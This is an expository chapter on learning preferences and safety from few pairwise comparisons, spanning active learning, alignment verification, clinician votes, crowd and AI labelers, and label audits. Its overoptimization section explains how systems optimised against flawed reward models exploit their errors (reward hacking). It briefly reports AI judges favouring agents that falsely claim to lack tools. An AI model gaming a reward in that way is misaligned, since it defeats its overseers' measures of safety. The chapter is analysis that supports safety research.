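How useful a chosen question is depends on the beliefs used to choose it. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when those beliefs are wrong. They simulated 50 people in each setting, who answered 5 to 50 comparisons between options with 3 to 15 features. They compared random questions with two active methods, one based on mutual information and one that asked about the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate.

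In some simulations, the person's preferences changed partway through. Some simulated people started to consider only their most important feature, much like the participants in the kidney studies who narrowed their criteria. Others switched to entirely new weights. Both active methods did better than random questions before the change. With five features and a change after ten questions, the mutual-information method regained its lead within about ten more questions when people narrowed to their most important feature. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the series, and sometimes did worse.

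The active methods recover slowly because earlier answers determine which questions they ask. After 30 answers, the program mostly asks about pairs that would be close under the old weights, and the answers may provide little information about the new ones. Random questions keep covering the whole range of options. But a complete change of weights is an extreme case, and most of the changes in the kidney studies were smaller.

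Choosing questions well also helped less when the learner used the wrong kind of reward function. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50, while the learner assumed a weighted sum. With few features, the active methods were no more accurate than asking random questions, and sometimes less accurate. With many features, the mutual-information method was slightly ahead after 30 comparisons. This matters because half of the people in the kidney interviews used thresholds or similar rules. The active methods did better with interactions between features, as long as there were few of them.

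The effect of noise depended on its source. When Keswani and colleagues added noise to the difference between the two options' rewards, the mutual-information method still beat random questions, even at high noise levels. When the weights varied from one answer to the next, neither active method had an advantage in almost every setting. The kidney studies are compatible with both kinds of noise, since each makes people less consistent when the options have similar rewards. To distinguish the two kinds, a researcher could repeat pairs that have equal reward gaps but different amounts of conflict between the features. If the weights vary, people should change their answers more often when there is more conflict.

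Keswani and colleagues suggest several remedies. A program can allow for interactions from the start and drop those the data don't support, or consider both weighted sums and if-then rules. It can also ignore the first few answers or give older ones less weight. However, each remedy loses some of the reduction in comparisons gained by choosing the questions well. If every new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, the estimate can never be more precise than one based on about 39 equally weighted answers, however many the user gives.

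Most of these remedies also require the designer to know which problem a user has. Mixing a few random questions in with the chosen ones would help the designer find out, because they provide a fair sample of pairs on which to test the program's predictions. But ten random questions give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, as rough as the estimate of stability from ten repeated pairs. That is enough to detect that the program has badly misunderstood the user, but not to show that it is reliable enough to decide who gets a bed.

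## What about safety can a few comparisons not reveal?

A learner that chooses its questions well needs fewer answers. But comparisons can't reveal some facts about safety at all, and they reveal others only after far more comparisons than one person can give.

### Better is not the same as safe

A user who considers all of a robot's movements safe may rank them in the same order as a user who considers them all dangerous. The two users' answers are then identical, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the Bradley-Terry predictions. A robot trained on the second user's answers would carry out the least dangerous movement, even though that user would rather it did nothing.

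*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proves that more comparisons can't eliminate the need for direct labels, which are judgements of single items. The learner in the paper has to sort items into two classes, such as safe and unsafe. It can ask for a direct label or ask which of two items is more likely to be safe. However many comparisons it makes, it needs at least as many direct labels as a learner that already knows the full ranking and only has to find where the safe items end.

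Comparisons are still useful in their method for sorting the items. Once the items are sorted, the program cuts the list into groups. It collects a few direct labels in the middle group, takes the majority, and discards the half of the list that can't contain the boundary. It repeats the labeling and discarding until one group remains.

With 20 robot movements, the boundary has 21 possible positions, so five error-free direct labels are enough to find it. But sorting the movements takes about 62 comparisons, while a user could judge all 20 directly with only 20 labels. The method is useful only when direct judgements are much harder to get than comparisons. Xu and colleagues give the example of patients whose exact condition only risky tests can establish, although a doctor can easily tell which of two patients is sicker.

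Mistakes in the ranking also limit what direct labels can achieve. Xu and colleagues show that if 1% of random pairs consist of a safe and an unsafe item in the wrong order, even the best boundary can misclassify 10% of the items in the worst case. To guarantee that no more than 1% of items are misclassified, such mistakes must occur in at most one pair in 10,000.

Another solution is to give the labeler something fixed to compare responses with. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option", which means rejecting a chatbot's response. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the odds that the labeler accepts it, so zero means a 50% chance of acceptance. A designer who requires a 99% chance must set the reward threshold at 4.6. This is consistent with the theorem, because accepting or rejecting a single response is a direct label in the form of a comparison. The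 reward also reflects only what the labeler finds acceptable, and labelers may accept a dangerous response because they missed the danger.

### How bad is a crash?

Comparisons also provide little information about how severe a disaster is. Suppose the reward is 0 for arriving on time, −1 for arriving late and −5 for crashing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user prefers arriving on time to crashing 99.3% of the time, so there is a 71% chance that the user never chooses the crash in 50 such comparisons. If the reward for crashing is −50, the user practically never chooses it. Fifty unanimous answers are therefore likely with either reward.

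The difference matters when a car has to weigh risks. If a fast route has a crash probability of q and a slow route is certain to make the car late, their expected rewards in the first case are −5q and −1, so the car would take the fast route whenever q is below 20%. In the second case the limit is 2%, which is still far too high a crash risk to accept just to be on time.

| Reward gap between arriving on time and crashing | Chance of no reversal in 50 comparisons | Crash risk the car accepts to avoid a delay worth 1 |
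|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 10% |
| 50 | practically 100% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.0001% |

Ruling out a gap of 5 with 95% confidence takes about 445 comparisons without a reversal, and ruling out 10 takes about 66,000. These figures assume that nobody presses the wrong button. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, people choose the crash 5.6% of the time when the gap is 5 and 5.0% when it is 50. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 15,000 comparisons.

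It is also doubtful that the gap measures severity at all, because consistent answers show that a choice is easy, and easy choices can be unimportant. Almost everyone would choose two euros over one every time, so the formula gives this pair a huge gap as well, although very little is at stake.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, describe the consequences for a system that must keep its average cost below a limit. They argue that accident costs have a long tail, because a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to remain in danger. A Bradley-Terry model can rank every run correctly and still greatly underestimate the cost of the worst runs. For example, if nine runs cost 1 each and a tenth costs 100, the average is 10.9. A model that gives the tenth run a cost of 5 produces the same ranking but an average of only 1.4, so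 the system would wrongly appear to meet a limit of 2.

Li and colleagues' remedy uses direct safety labels and pushes the estimated cost of each unsafe run past the limit by a margin δ. They prove that this gives the estimated costs a heavier tail, but that tail isn't necessarily accurate. An "unsafe" label doesn't show how unsafe a run was, so it can't be used to determine how large δ should be.

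Questions must include gambles to measure severity. A user could choose between a trip that is certain to arrive late and a fast trip with a stated chance of a crash. Someone who switches at a risk of 1 in 10,000 treats a crash as 10,000 times as bad as a delay. There are about 20 doublings between one in a million and certainty, so five error-free answers would locate the switching point to within a factor of two.

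But gambles are harder to judge than certain outcomes. Few people have a settled view on whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 is too much to save ten minutes. The formula also predicts many errors. If the delay is worth 1, a user who faces a negligible crash risk will choose the fast trip only 73% of the time. Replacing the delay with a sure loss worth 3, such as missing an appointment, would raise this to 95%.

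### Dangers that never come up

A hazard that occurs in 1% of pairs is absent from 50 random pairs 60% of the time, so the labeler often has no chance to react to it. Designers can add hazards to the questions, but only those that someone has already thought of.

The same arithmetic limits what a test can show. If a trained program correctly predicts 50 new answers in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The table shows how many answers are needed to rule out lower error rates, and how long they would take to label at the speeds given in the earlier section on effort.

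| Error rate to rule out | Correct predictions needed in a row | Time for robot videos | Time for long clinical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 50 | 22 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2.2 hours | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 22 hours | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 216 hours | 1,500 hours |

A single wrong prediction raises the number of comparisons needed to show an error rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Some correct predictions will inevitably look wrong because people make mistakes when they answer. If one answer in twenty is a mistake, even a perfect program will match 50 answers in a row only 8% of the time. Even an error rate of 0.1% is not reassuring for a car that makes thousands of decisions a day.

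### A driving test for robots

Testing can take much less effort if the tester knows something about how the robot makes decisions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest set of questions that can show whether a robot shares a person's values. They compare this to a driving test. Once the test exists, the robot answers the questions, so a longer test doesn't tire the person.

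They call a robot aligned if everything it does is optimal under the person's reward function. Their exact test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always maximizes some reward function. It also assumes that this function is a weighted sum of features that the person's reward function uses too. Each pair of a right and a wrong action then gives a condition on the robot's weights w:

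w · (expected features after the right action − expected features after the wrong action) > 0

A robot whose weights meet all of these conditions is aligned. Many of the conditions follow from others, so the test can leave those out.

In one example, a robot moves across an island made of grid squares. Its reward is 50 for reaching the goal, -1 for each square of land and -50 for each square of water. Two questions about pairs of paths are enough for the test. The first checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the second that it would rather cross land than water. Any rational robot that answers both correctly will take an optimal path from every square, including squares that don't appear in the questions.

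Two questions are enough because the robot's whole behaviour depends on a few weights, but this requires assuming that the robot is rational. Brown and colleagues note that if a tester can only ask a robot what it would do in a given square, a correct answer doesn't prove that the robot would do the same thing next time.

The assumption about features is just as strong. If the robot has no feature for black ice, it can't give black ice a weight, and a test built from the same features won't cover it. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can learn the features. They also cite methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain a person's input and ask for more. But these methods need input that involves the missing feature, and 50 random pairs may contain none.

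Most people can't write down their reward function either, so the test has to be built from their comparisons. Brown and colleagues tried this in a simulated driving task. With a simulated labeler, their best tests distinguished aligned from misaligned reward functions with 100% accuracy, and asking more than 50 questions improved accuracy very little. One of the perfect tests needed only six of the 100 comparisons the labeler had answered. In a pilot study with real people's labels, the test was only 72% accurate.

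### Avoiding unfamiliar options

A system can also reduce the danger by avoiding options about which the labels provide little information. More labels don't necessarily improve coverage, the extent to which the compared options represent the situations the system will meet. Pukdee and colleagues showed that training matches people's choices only on the kinds of pairs in the data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) similarly finds that when labelers pick the best of several responses, what the reward model learns depends on both the quality of the winners and which responses they are compared with.

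In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give an example in which more data of the same kind doesn't help. A program fits rewards for four possible actions to the comparisons in the standard way, then picks the action with the highest fitted reward. With the pairs they chose, it loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, however many comparisons it has.

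For example, suppose a user has compared movements A and B a thousand times, but A and C only once. C is worse than A by 1, but there is still a 27% chance that the user chose C in that single comparison. If so, the standard fit ranks C highest, and another thousand comparisons of A and B won't correct the mistake.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao recommend pessimistic learning, which uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the best estimate:

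cautious reward = estimated reward − k × standard error

With k = 2, a familiar movement with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.3 has a cautious reward of 0.4. An unfamiliar movement with an estimate of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.9 has a cautious reward of −0.3, so the robot chooses the familiar one. The program measures both relative to a reference option, for which the paper suggests the most common option in the data. In the four-action example, the loss from pessimistic learning shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

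The general guarantee is less helpful for safety. It is weak unless the comparisons cover the best available behaviour, so it offers little assurance about a robot whose training data never included a safe way around an obstacle. It is also weakest when the outcomes include severe disasters, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the largest possible reward. That factor is about 150 if rewards can be as large as 5, and about 5 × 10²¹ if they can be as large as 50.

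Avoiding unfamiliar options is a sensible precaution for a robot that can stay where it is, but a hospital must give the kidney to someone. A pessimistic rule would tend to pass over patients with rare combinations of features, just because surgeons had answered few questions about similar people.

### What clinicians prefer

People may also prefer an option for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Elhassan and colleagues studied this with clinicians who compared chatbot answers to medical questions. The clinicians chose the better answer and also rated answers on several criteria, from −2 (dangerous or materially misleading) to +2 (strong). The researchers counted ratings of −1 or −2 as failures. They compared choices with ratings in 5,168 pairs where the same clinician had rated both answers, although some pairs lacked ratings on some criteria.

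| Criterion | Pairs | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Clinicians rated the chosen answer no better on harmlessness than the other in 46.0% of the 5,162 votes, and worse in 4.0%. The chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available criteria in 19.8% of all votes. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

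These figures support the milder conclusion that a vote is good evidence of which answer the clinician considers safer, if the clinician sees a difference, but doesn't show whether there was a difference or whether both answers were dangerous. Most of the 46.0% are ties, in which the clinician found both answers equally harmless and had to choose on other grounds. When the ratings differed, the clinician chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time.

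The agreement between votes and ratings may also look better than it should, because the same person gave both. If a clinician overlooks a missing warning, both the vote and the rating will be wrong.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers best predicted the votes. They used a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. Whether an answer refused to help or told the patient to seek care made almost no difference. They take this as evidence that surface features influence votes slightly more than safety does.

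However, all the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups must largely explain the same votes. Completeness is also more than a surface feature, because leaving out the line about chest pain makes an answer both incomplete and unsafe.

The link between preference and safety is much weaker when the votes are combined to rank whole models. Clinicians gave the most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, a failing rating on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, the correlation between preference score and failure rate is about −0.06. One of the paper's figures gives −0.61, which the table doesn't support.

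This comparison isn't very informative about the models because they answered different questions. Some had to interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity, a task on which 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy. The results for medical specialties also need careful interpretation. The paper calls general surgery a "safe haven" because none of the 41 answers in that specialty failed, but a true failure rate of 7% is compatible with that result.

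Elhassan and colleagues point out that more votes would make the preference ranking more precise but would not make it a safety ranking. They therefore reverse every vote in which the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley-Terry model, which changes the order of the models considerably. The result is still only a ranking, whereas the ratings used to correct it already show how often each model fails.

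### How optimisation magnifies errors

A system trained on a reward model can learn the wrong behaviour even if the model predicts most choices correctly. Training pushes the system towards the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction may be high only because of an error.

In the five-feature example, the overestimate shrinks as the number of labels grows. Suppose the robot can combine the features in any way, up to a fixed total size, and picks the combination with the highest predicted reward. After 20 labels, the predicted reward of its choice is about twice the true reward. After 60 labels it is about a third too high, and after 500 it is about 4% too high. For a movement picked at random, the errors would be as likely to lower the prediction as to raise it.

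Gao and colleagues studied this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A "gold" reward model labeled pairs of responses in place of people, and the researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on these labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. One optimization method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

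As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected responses are from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gold score peaks when d = α/(2β). Larger language models performed better overall but had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

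*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the system produces it | True acceptability | Score from a flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks outputs 1 and 2 correctly, and output 3 is absent from 96% of random pairs. But best-of-n sampling selects output 3 whenever it appears. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one sample, rises to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.58 with 50 and 0.41 with 200. The average score rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.64. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, and here a single rare output causes it.

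With few labels, such an error is easy to miss. Fifty random pairs would contain output 3 about twice on average, with a 13% chance of not containing it at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general problem as distribution shift, in which optimisation leads the system towards responses that the preference data barely cover.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every reward is too high by the same amount, best-of-n sampling still picks the right output. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimisation makes more common. In the five-feature example, the robot gets about 70% of the best possible reward after only 20 answers, because its features include everything the user cares about.

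It is unclear how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, didn't identify an explicit law for its effect.

A common precaution is to limit how far training can move a system from its original behaviour. InstructGPT's training included such a limit, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's results on pessimism help explain why it works. *PIRA* (2025) objects that these limits often leave some of the model's potential unused. It also describes methods that combine several reward models or take their uncertainty into account. But if the reward models learn from the same 50 pairs, and none includes output 3, they may all make the same mistake about it.

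Methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, don't avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods degrade in a similar way, sometimes before completing one pass through the data. It also reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before.

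A designer who can get only 60 answers should therefore save some questions until after the system has been optimised. Output 3 appears 98% of the time after best-of-200 sampling, but it is so rare beforehand that a question about it would seem hardly worth asking.

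## Can the missing labels come from other people or from AI systems?

When a user can answer only 60 questions, a designer can try to get more labels from elsewhere. A robot may have learned similar tasks before, other people may have compared similar options, and an AI system can label as many pairs as the designer can pay for. These labels help only to the extent that they match the answers this user, or a careful expert, would have given.

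### Labels from earlier tasks

Much of what a robot learns from opening windows and drawers also applies to opening doors. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses this overlap by pretraining a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, then adapting it to a new task with a few new comparisons.

Fitting one reward model to all the earlier tasks at once would give a compromise that might suit none of them. Hejna and Sadigh instead use a method called MAML, which looks for starting weights ψ that a small correction can adapt to any of the tasks:

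min over ψ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ))

Here Lᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons for task i, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α is the size of the correction. The formula uses the loss after the correction, so the starting weights ψ can fit every task badly as long as they are easy to adjust. For a new task, the program starts from ψ and makes such corrections using the user's answers. Whenever new answers arrive, it returns to ψ and refits the model to all the answers so far.

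The pretraining used ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 25 variants of each and 6,000 comparisons per variant, for a total of 1.5 million labels, all computed from known reward functions. On six new tasks, the method then nearly always succeeded with a twentieth of the answers used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that uses no data from other tasks. But PEBBLE needed 25,000 answers to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250, about 20 times the 60 answers in the five-feature example.

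Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with people, on tasks that needed fewer answers. One expert user trained robots on four simulated tasks, and three more people did one of these tasks, in which an arm had to reach a hidden target. All four users gave 48 answers per robot and got better results with the pretrained reward model than with PEBBLE. Results declined only when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward function. All four users knew the field, so a patient or a commuter might find the questions harder.

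Even the expert had trouble with some of the questions. The program picked pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, and the two clips often looked identical to a person because they differed only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting users skip questions and by adding more random pairs. In simulations, choosing questions by disagreement had helped a lot on the drawer task but made no difference on some other tasks.

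Pretraining also carries over assumptions from the earlier tasks. When the new task was to close a door, PEBBLE made good progress, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it. The pretrained model favoured grasping the handle first, which made the task harder to learn. Grasping the handle might be an advantage with a real door, but the user hadn't asked for it. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

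Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and moved them to a real robot arm. Across four goals, the arm or the block it was pushing ended an average of 5.6 to 18.8 centimetres from the goal, compared with 10.5 to 28.0 centimetres for PEBBLE. They counted an attempt as successful within 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing, so the average distance was too large to count as a success for any of the goals, and would be too large for an arm working next to a wheelchair.

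### A crowd's shared idea of safety

People who disagree about how fast a car should go mostly agree that it shouldn't leave the road. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn this common ground from people with different goals. They assume that each user's reward has two parts:

reward = personal part + shared part

The shared part is −K for every unsafe step and 0 for every other step. If K is large enough, all users prefer any safe clip to any unsafe one, whatever their personal tastes. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited crowd data then scores every safe clip above every unsafe one.

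The proof requires K to be more than twice the number of steps in a clip, multiplied by the largest personal reward in a single step. If that reward is 1 and a clip has 16 steps, K must exceed 32. The experiments used a K of 10 with clips of 16 or 64 steps, so the proof doesn't cover them, and a simulated user could accept one unsafe step in exchange for enough progress towards a goal.

The obvious way to use the crowd's reward model is to add its score to the reward for the new task, but that score also reflects the tastes of whoever gave the most labels. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the model's ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. A share of more than 50% guarantees this when there are two options, and more than 90% guarantees it when there are ten.

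Lin and Brown avoid adding the scores. Their program reads 16 comparisons from one user at a time and summarises that user's taste in four numbers. It then learns a behaviour for each taste. For a new task, a second program chooses which of these behaviours to use at each moment, solely to maximise the new task's reward. Because every behaviour comes from users who avoid danger, any combination should avoid it too.

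They tested two versions in six simulated environments, where a robot had to reach targets or move in a given way without entering forbidden areas or breaking a speed limit. Safe-VPL learns a reward function before it learns the behaviours, while Safe-CPL's final step trains the behaviours directly on the comparisons. On average, Safe-VPL committed 3% as many safety violations as a baseline robot trained only on the task reward, and Safe-CPL committed 2% as many. Both earned over 90% of the task reward of a system that knew the true safety rule. Safe-VPL did worse when the robot had to steer around hazards to a target, committing 17% as many violations as the baseline.

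Lin and Brown also compared two ways of dividing the labeling work. With dense annotation, every user labels the same pairs. With sparse annotation, each user labels different pairs, but the total number of labels is the same. Switching from dense to sparse annotation barely changed task performance, but violations rose from 2% to 3% of the baseline for Safe-VPL and from 2% to 10% for Safe-CPL. Lin and Brown call this a slight degradation, but the fivefold increase for Safe-CPL would matter for the safety of people near the robot.

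Even the sparse version had plenty of labels. Its "crowd" consisted of two or four kinds of simulated user, and each kind supplied 80,000 comparisons. When Lin and Brown used less data, safety declined most, and task performance declined only mildly. Safety also declined when they kept the total fixed but put fewer comparisons in each set. If a set contains mostly pairs of unsafe clips, the program may treat "less unsafe" as something the user likes. This problem could be severe with real people, who might give 20 answers each.

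### When one person differs from the crowd

Crowd data helps typical users and can harm unusual ones. Suppose the learner in the five-feature example knows how other people weigh one feature, how close the robot comes. Their weights average 0.5, meaning that most people like the robot to come closer, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This knowledge carries as much information about a new user's weight as 20 of the user's own answers, and the learner combines the two in proportion to their information:

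estimate = (own information × own estimate + crowd information × crowd average) / total information

The table shows how often the learner gets the direction of the preference wrong for a typical user and for a wheelchair user who wants the robot to keep its distance.

| User's true weight | 20 own answers | 20 own answers and the crowd | 60 own answers | 60 own answers and the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
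| 0.5 (typical) | 16% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| −0.5 (wheelchair user) | 16% | 50% | 4% | 12% |

With 20 answers, the crowd reduces the typical user's risk to an eighth but leaves the wheelchair user with about a 50% risk. It is hard to identify which kind of user the learner has, because doing so requires the same answers that the method is meant to save. Grouping similar users helps only if the crowd includes enough people like the current user.

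People may also agree on what is dangerous but differ in how much danger they accept. Lin and Brown consider users who share the same measure of risk but have different limits. These users all reject a behaviour only when it breaks the most permissive limit. If nine people accept a robot passing half a metre away and a tenth person needs a metre and a half, their shared rule is a minimum of half a metre, which is too close for the tenth person.

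Pooling labels can also hide expert judgment. Suppose one clinician in ten notices that an answer about chest pain omits a warning, and always picks the alternative that includes it. The rest don't notice, and pick the incomplete answer 60% of the time because it reads more smoothly. The safer answer then gets only 46% of the votes, and a reward model trained on them will rank it lower however many clinicians vote. This differs from the wheelchair case because most of the voters would change their minds if someone pointed out the omission. A designer should therefore average people's votes only when all of them can recognize the differences that matter between the answers.

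### AI labelers

The third source of labels is a language model that reads both options and picks one. This approach to training for safety began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. The model receives a request, two responses and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, and the program drew one at random for each comparison. People still labeled which responses were more helpful.

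The AI labeler gives a probability for each option. If it gives the first response 80%, the training program uses 0.8 as the label instead of 1. The loss for that pair is smallest when the reward model also predicts 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training therefore moves the rewards less when the labeler is less certain.

A person can write a principle in minutes, and the AI labeler can apply it to millions of pairs. But like the written traffic rules described earlier, a principle works only if people can state what they want, and stating it is the whole difficulty in the kidney example.

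AI labelers also vary widely in how well they apply principles. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked AI labelers to pick the better recording in each of 1,171 pairs, where the recordings showed AI agents using software tools to carry out requests. They swapped the order of each pair to cancel out any bias towards the first or second position. In 51 of the pairs, the labelers had to judge whether the agent had properly refused a harmful request. Accuracy on these ranged from 41% for one small model to 85% for GPT-5, where guessing would score 50%. With only 51 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 73% to 92%.

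Qwen-Plus had the best average across all the tasks but scored only 56% on refusals, so general ability was a poor guide to judgement about safety. Newer models may well do better. Some of the errors followed a pattern. The AI labelers tended to favour an agent that said it lacked the tools for a harmful request over one that refused on principle. They also often failed to penalize an agent for doing something unsafe at the end of a long, otherwise helpful session. Accuracy fell sharply on long recordings, and several labelers did worse than chance on the longest ones.

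These scores measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, which came mainly from a panel of other AI models. They don't show how often an AI labeler would agree with a surgeon about a treatment plan. Comparing AI labels with the clinicians' votes described earlier would be a closer test, but an AI labeler could match those votes perfectly and still miss dangers the clinicians missed.

### Sending the hard cases to people

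A designer can combine the two kinds of labeler by letting AI systems label most pairs and asking a person about the rest. This requires a way to find the pairs that need a person. Wang and colleagues looked for disagreement among three AI judges, which scored each recording from 1 to 5 against written criteria. A further AI review followed if the scores differed by two points or more, if the judges disagreed about a serious fault such as a safety violation, or if candidates tied. The researchers discarded recordings that remained unclear.

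Discarding unclear cases makes sense for a benchmark, which needs reliable answers. A safety-critical system will encounter such cases in use, so its designer should send them to a person instead. Because the benchmark leaves out unclear cases, AI labelers would probably score lower on the full range of cases than on the benchmark.

Disagreement between AI judges helps find wrong labels only when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges label 1,000 pairs, each judge is wrong about 10% of them, and a person settles every pair on which the judges disagree. If the judges' errors are independent, the person has to label about 270 pairs, and only about one of the 730 unanimous labels is wrong. Suppose instead that all three judges make half of their errors on the same pairs, and the rest independently. The person then labels only about 140 pairs, but about 50 unanimous labels are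 wrong. The second case looks better to the designer because the judges agree more often and the person has less work.

Some users can't answer even 140 questions. The questions are also harder than average, so the person's answers will be slower and less reliable than on a random sample. And if the designer asks only about pairs where the judges disagree, nobody will check the 50 pairs where they agree on the wrong answer.

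### What an audit of 100 labels can establish

The main objection to AI labelers is that they still require scarce human answers, for auditing instead of training, because someone has to check the AI labels before a hospital can rely on them.

Having an expert check a sample of AI labels instead of labeling every pair can still save a lot of work. Suppose a doctor checks 100 AI labels, drawn at random, and finds five errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 11.3%. If the doctor finds none, the rate is probably below 3%. Checking 100 labels gives about the same precision whether the AI labeler produced a thousand or a million. At three minutes per pair of long clinical texts, the audit takes five hours, while labeling 200,000 pairs by hand, roughly the number used for InstructGPT, would take 10,000 hours.

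Audit answers can also improve estimates based on AI labels. Suppose an AI labeler judges the more cautious response to be better in 70% of 10,000 pairs, and a doctor labels 100 of the same pairs. Designers can use the difference between the doctor's labels and the AI's on those 100 pairs to correct the 70% figure for the whole set. If the two disagree on 10% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the corrected figure is about as precise as one based on 210 labels from the doctor alone. The AI labels roughly halve the number of pairs the doctor has to label, but they are far from a replacement for expert labels.

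Using an AI system saves less labeling when the preference belongs to one user. Only the wheelchair user can check the system's guesses about how close the robot should come, and if the guesses are poor, the user also has to supply the right answers. The program can learn from the answers the user gives during this check, but it then needs new answers to measure whether it has improved.

An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 2% of pairs involve a dangerous drug interaction. One AI labeler gets all of these wrong, along with 3% of the other pairs. Another gets a random 5% of all pairs wrong. Both have an error rate of about 5%, so an audit of 100 random labels will find about five errors for each. About two of the first labeler's five errors will involve a drug interaction, which could easily be chance. When a reward model learns from thousands of labels,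 random errors mostly cancel out, but the first labeler's errors consistently train it to treat dangerous interactions as acceptable.

Checking 50 pairs with drug interactions would expose the first labeler immediately, but somebody has to suspect the problem beforehand. Wang and colleagues took a step toward such targeted checks in their human audit, in which people checked all 51 pairs on refusing harmful requests and 80 from each of the three other categories. A proportional sample of the same size, 291 pairs, would have included only about 13 of the safety pairs.

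Two people independently chose the better recording in each pair, and a third, more senior person settled their disagreements. Wang and colleagues report a kappa between the first two people of 0.86 for the safety pairs, 0.81 for requests that the available tools couldn't help with, 0.75 for recovering from errors and 0.71 for complex planning. This agreement shows that the questions had fairly clear answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the labels are reliable, but the kappa values don't give an error rate for the AI labels because they don't measure how often the two people agreed with the AI panel.

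Disagreement between the two people also limits how precise an audit can be. If each position was equally likely to hold the better recording, a kappa of 0.86 means that they disagreed on about 7% of pairs, and 0.71 means about 14%. If an auditor is wrong 10% of the time and an AI labeler is independently wrong 5% of the time, they will disagree on 14% of pairs, mostly because of the auditor's mistakes. Auditors may therefore need training and a second opinion, as the labelers of the driving scenes did, and both take more of the scarce human time.

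### Errors that the labeler and the trained model share

An audit of labels covers only the pairs that existed before training. Training on those labels then shifts the system toward behaviour that the AI labeler wrongly rewards. In the drug interaction example, the trained model might learn to leave out interaction warnings because the reward model scores shorter answers higher. If the designer tests the trained model with the same AI labeler, the labeler will overlook the missing warnings again, and the model will pass.

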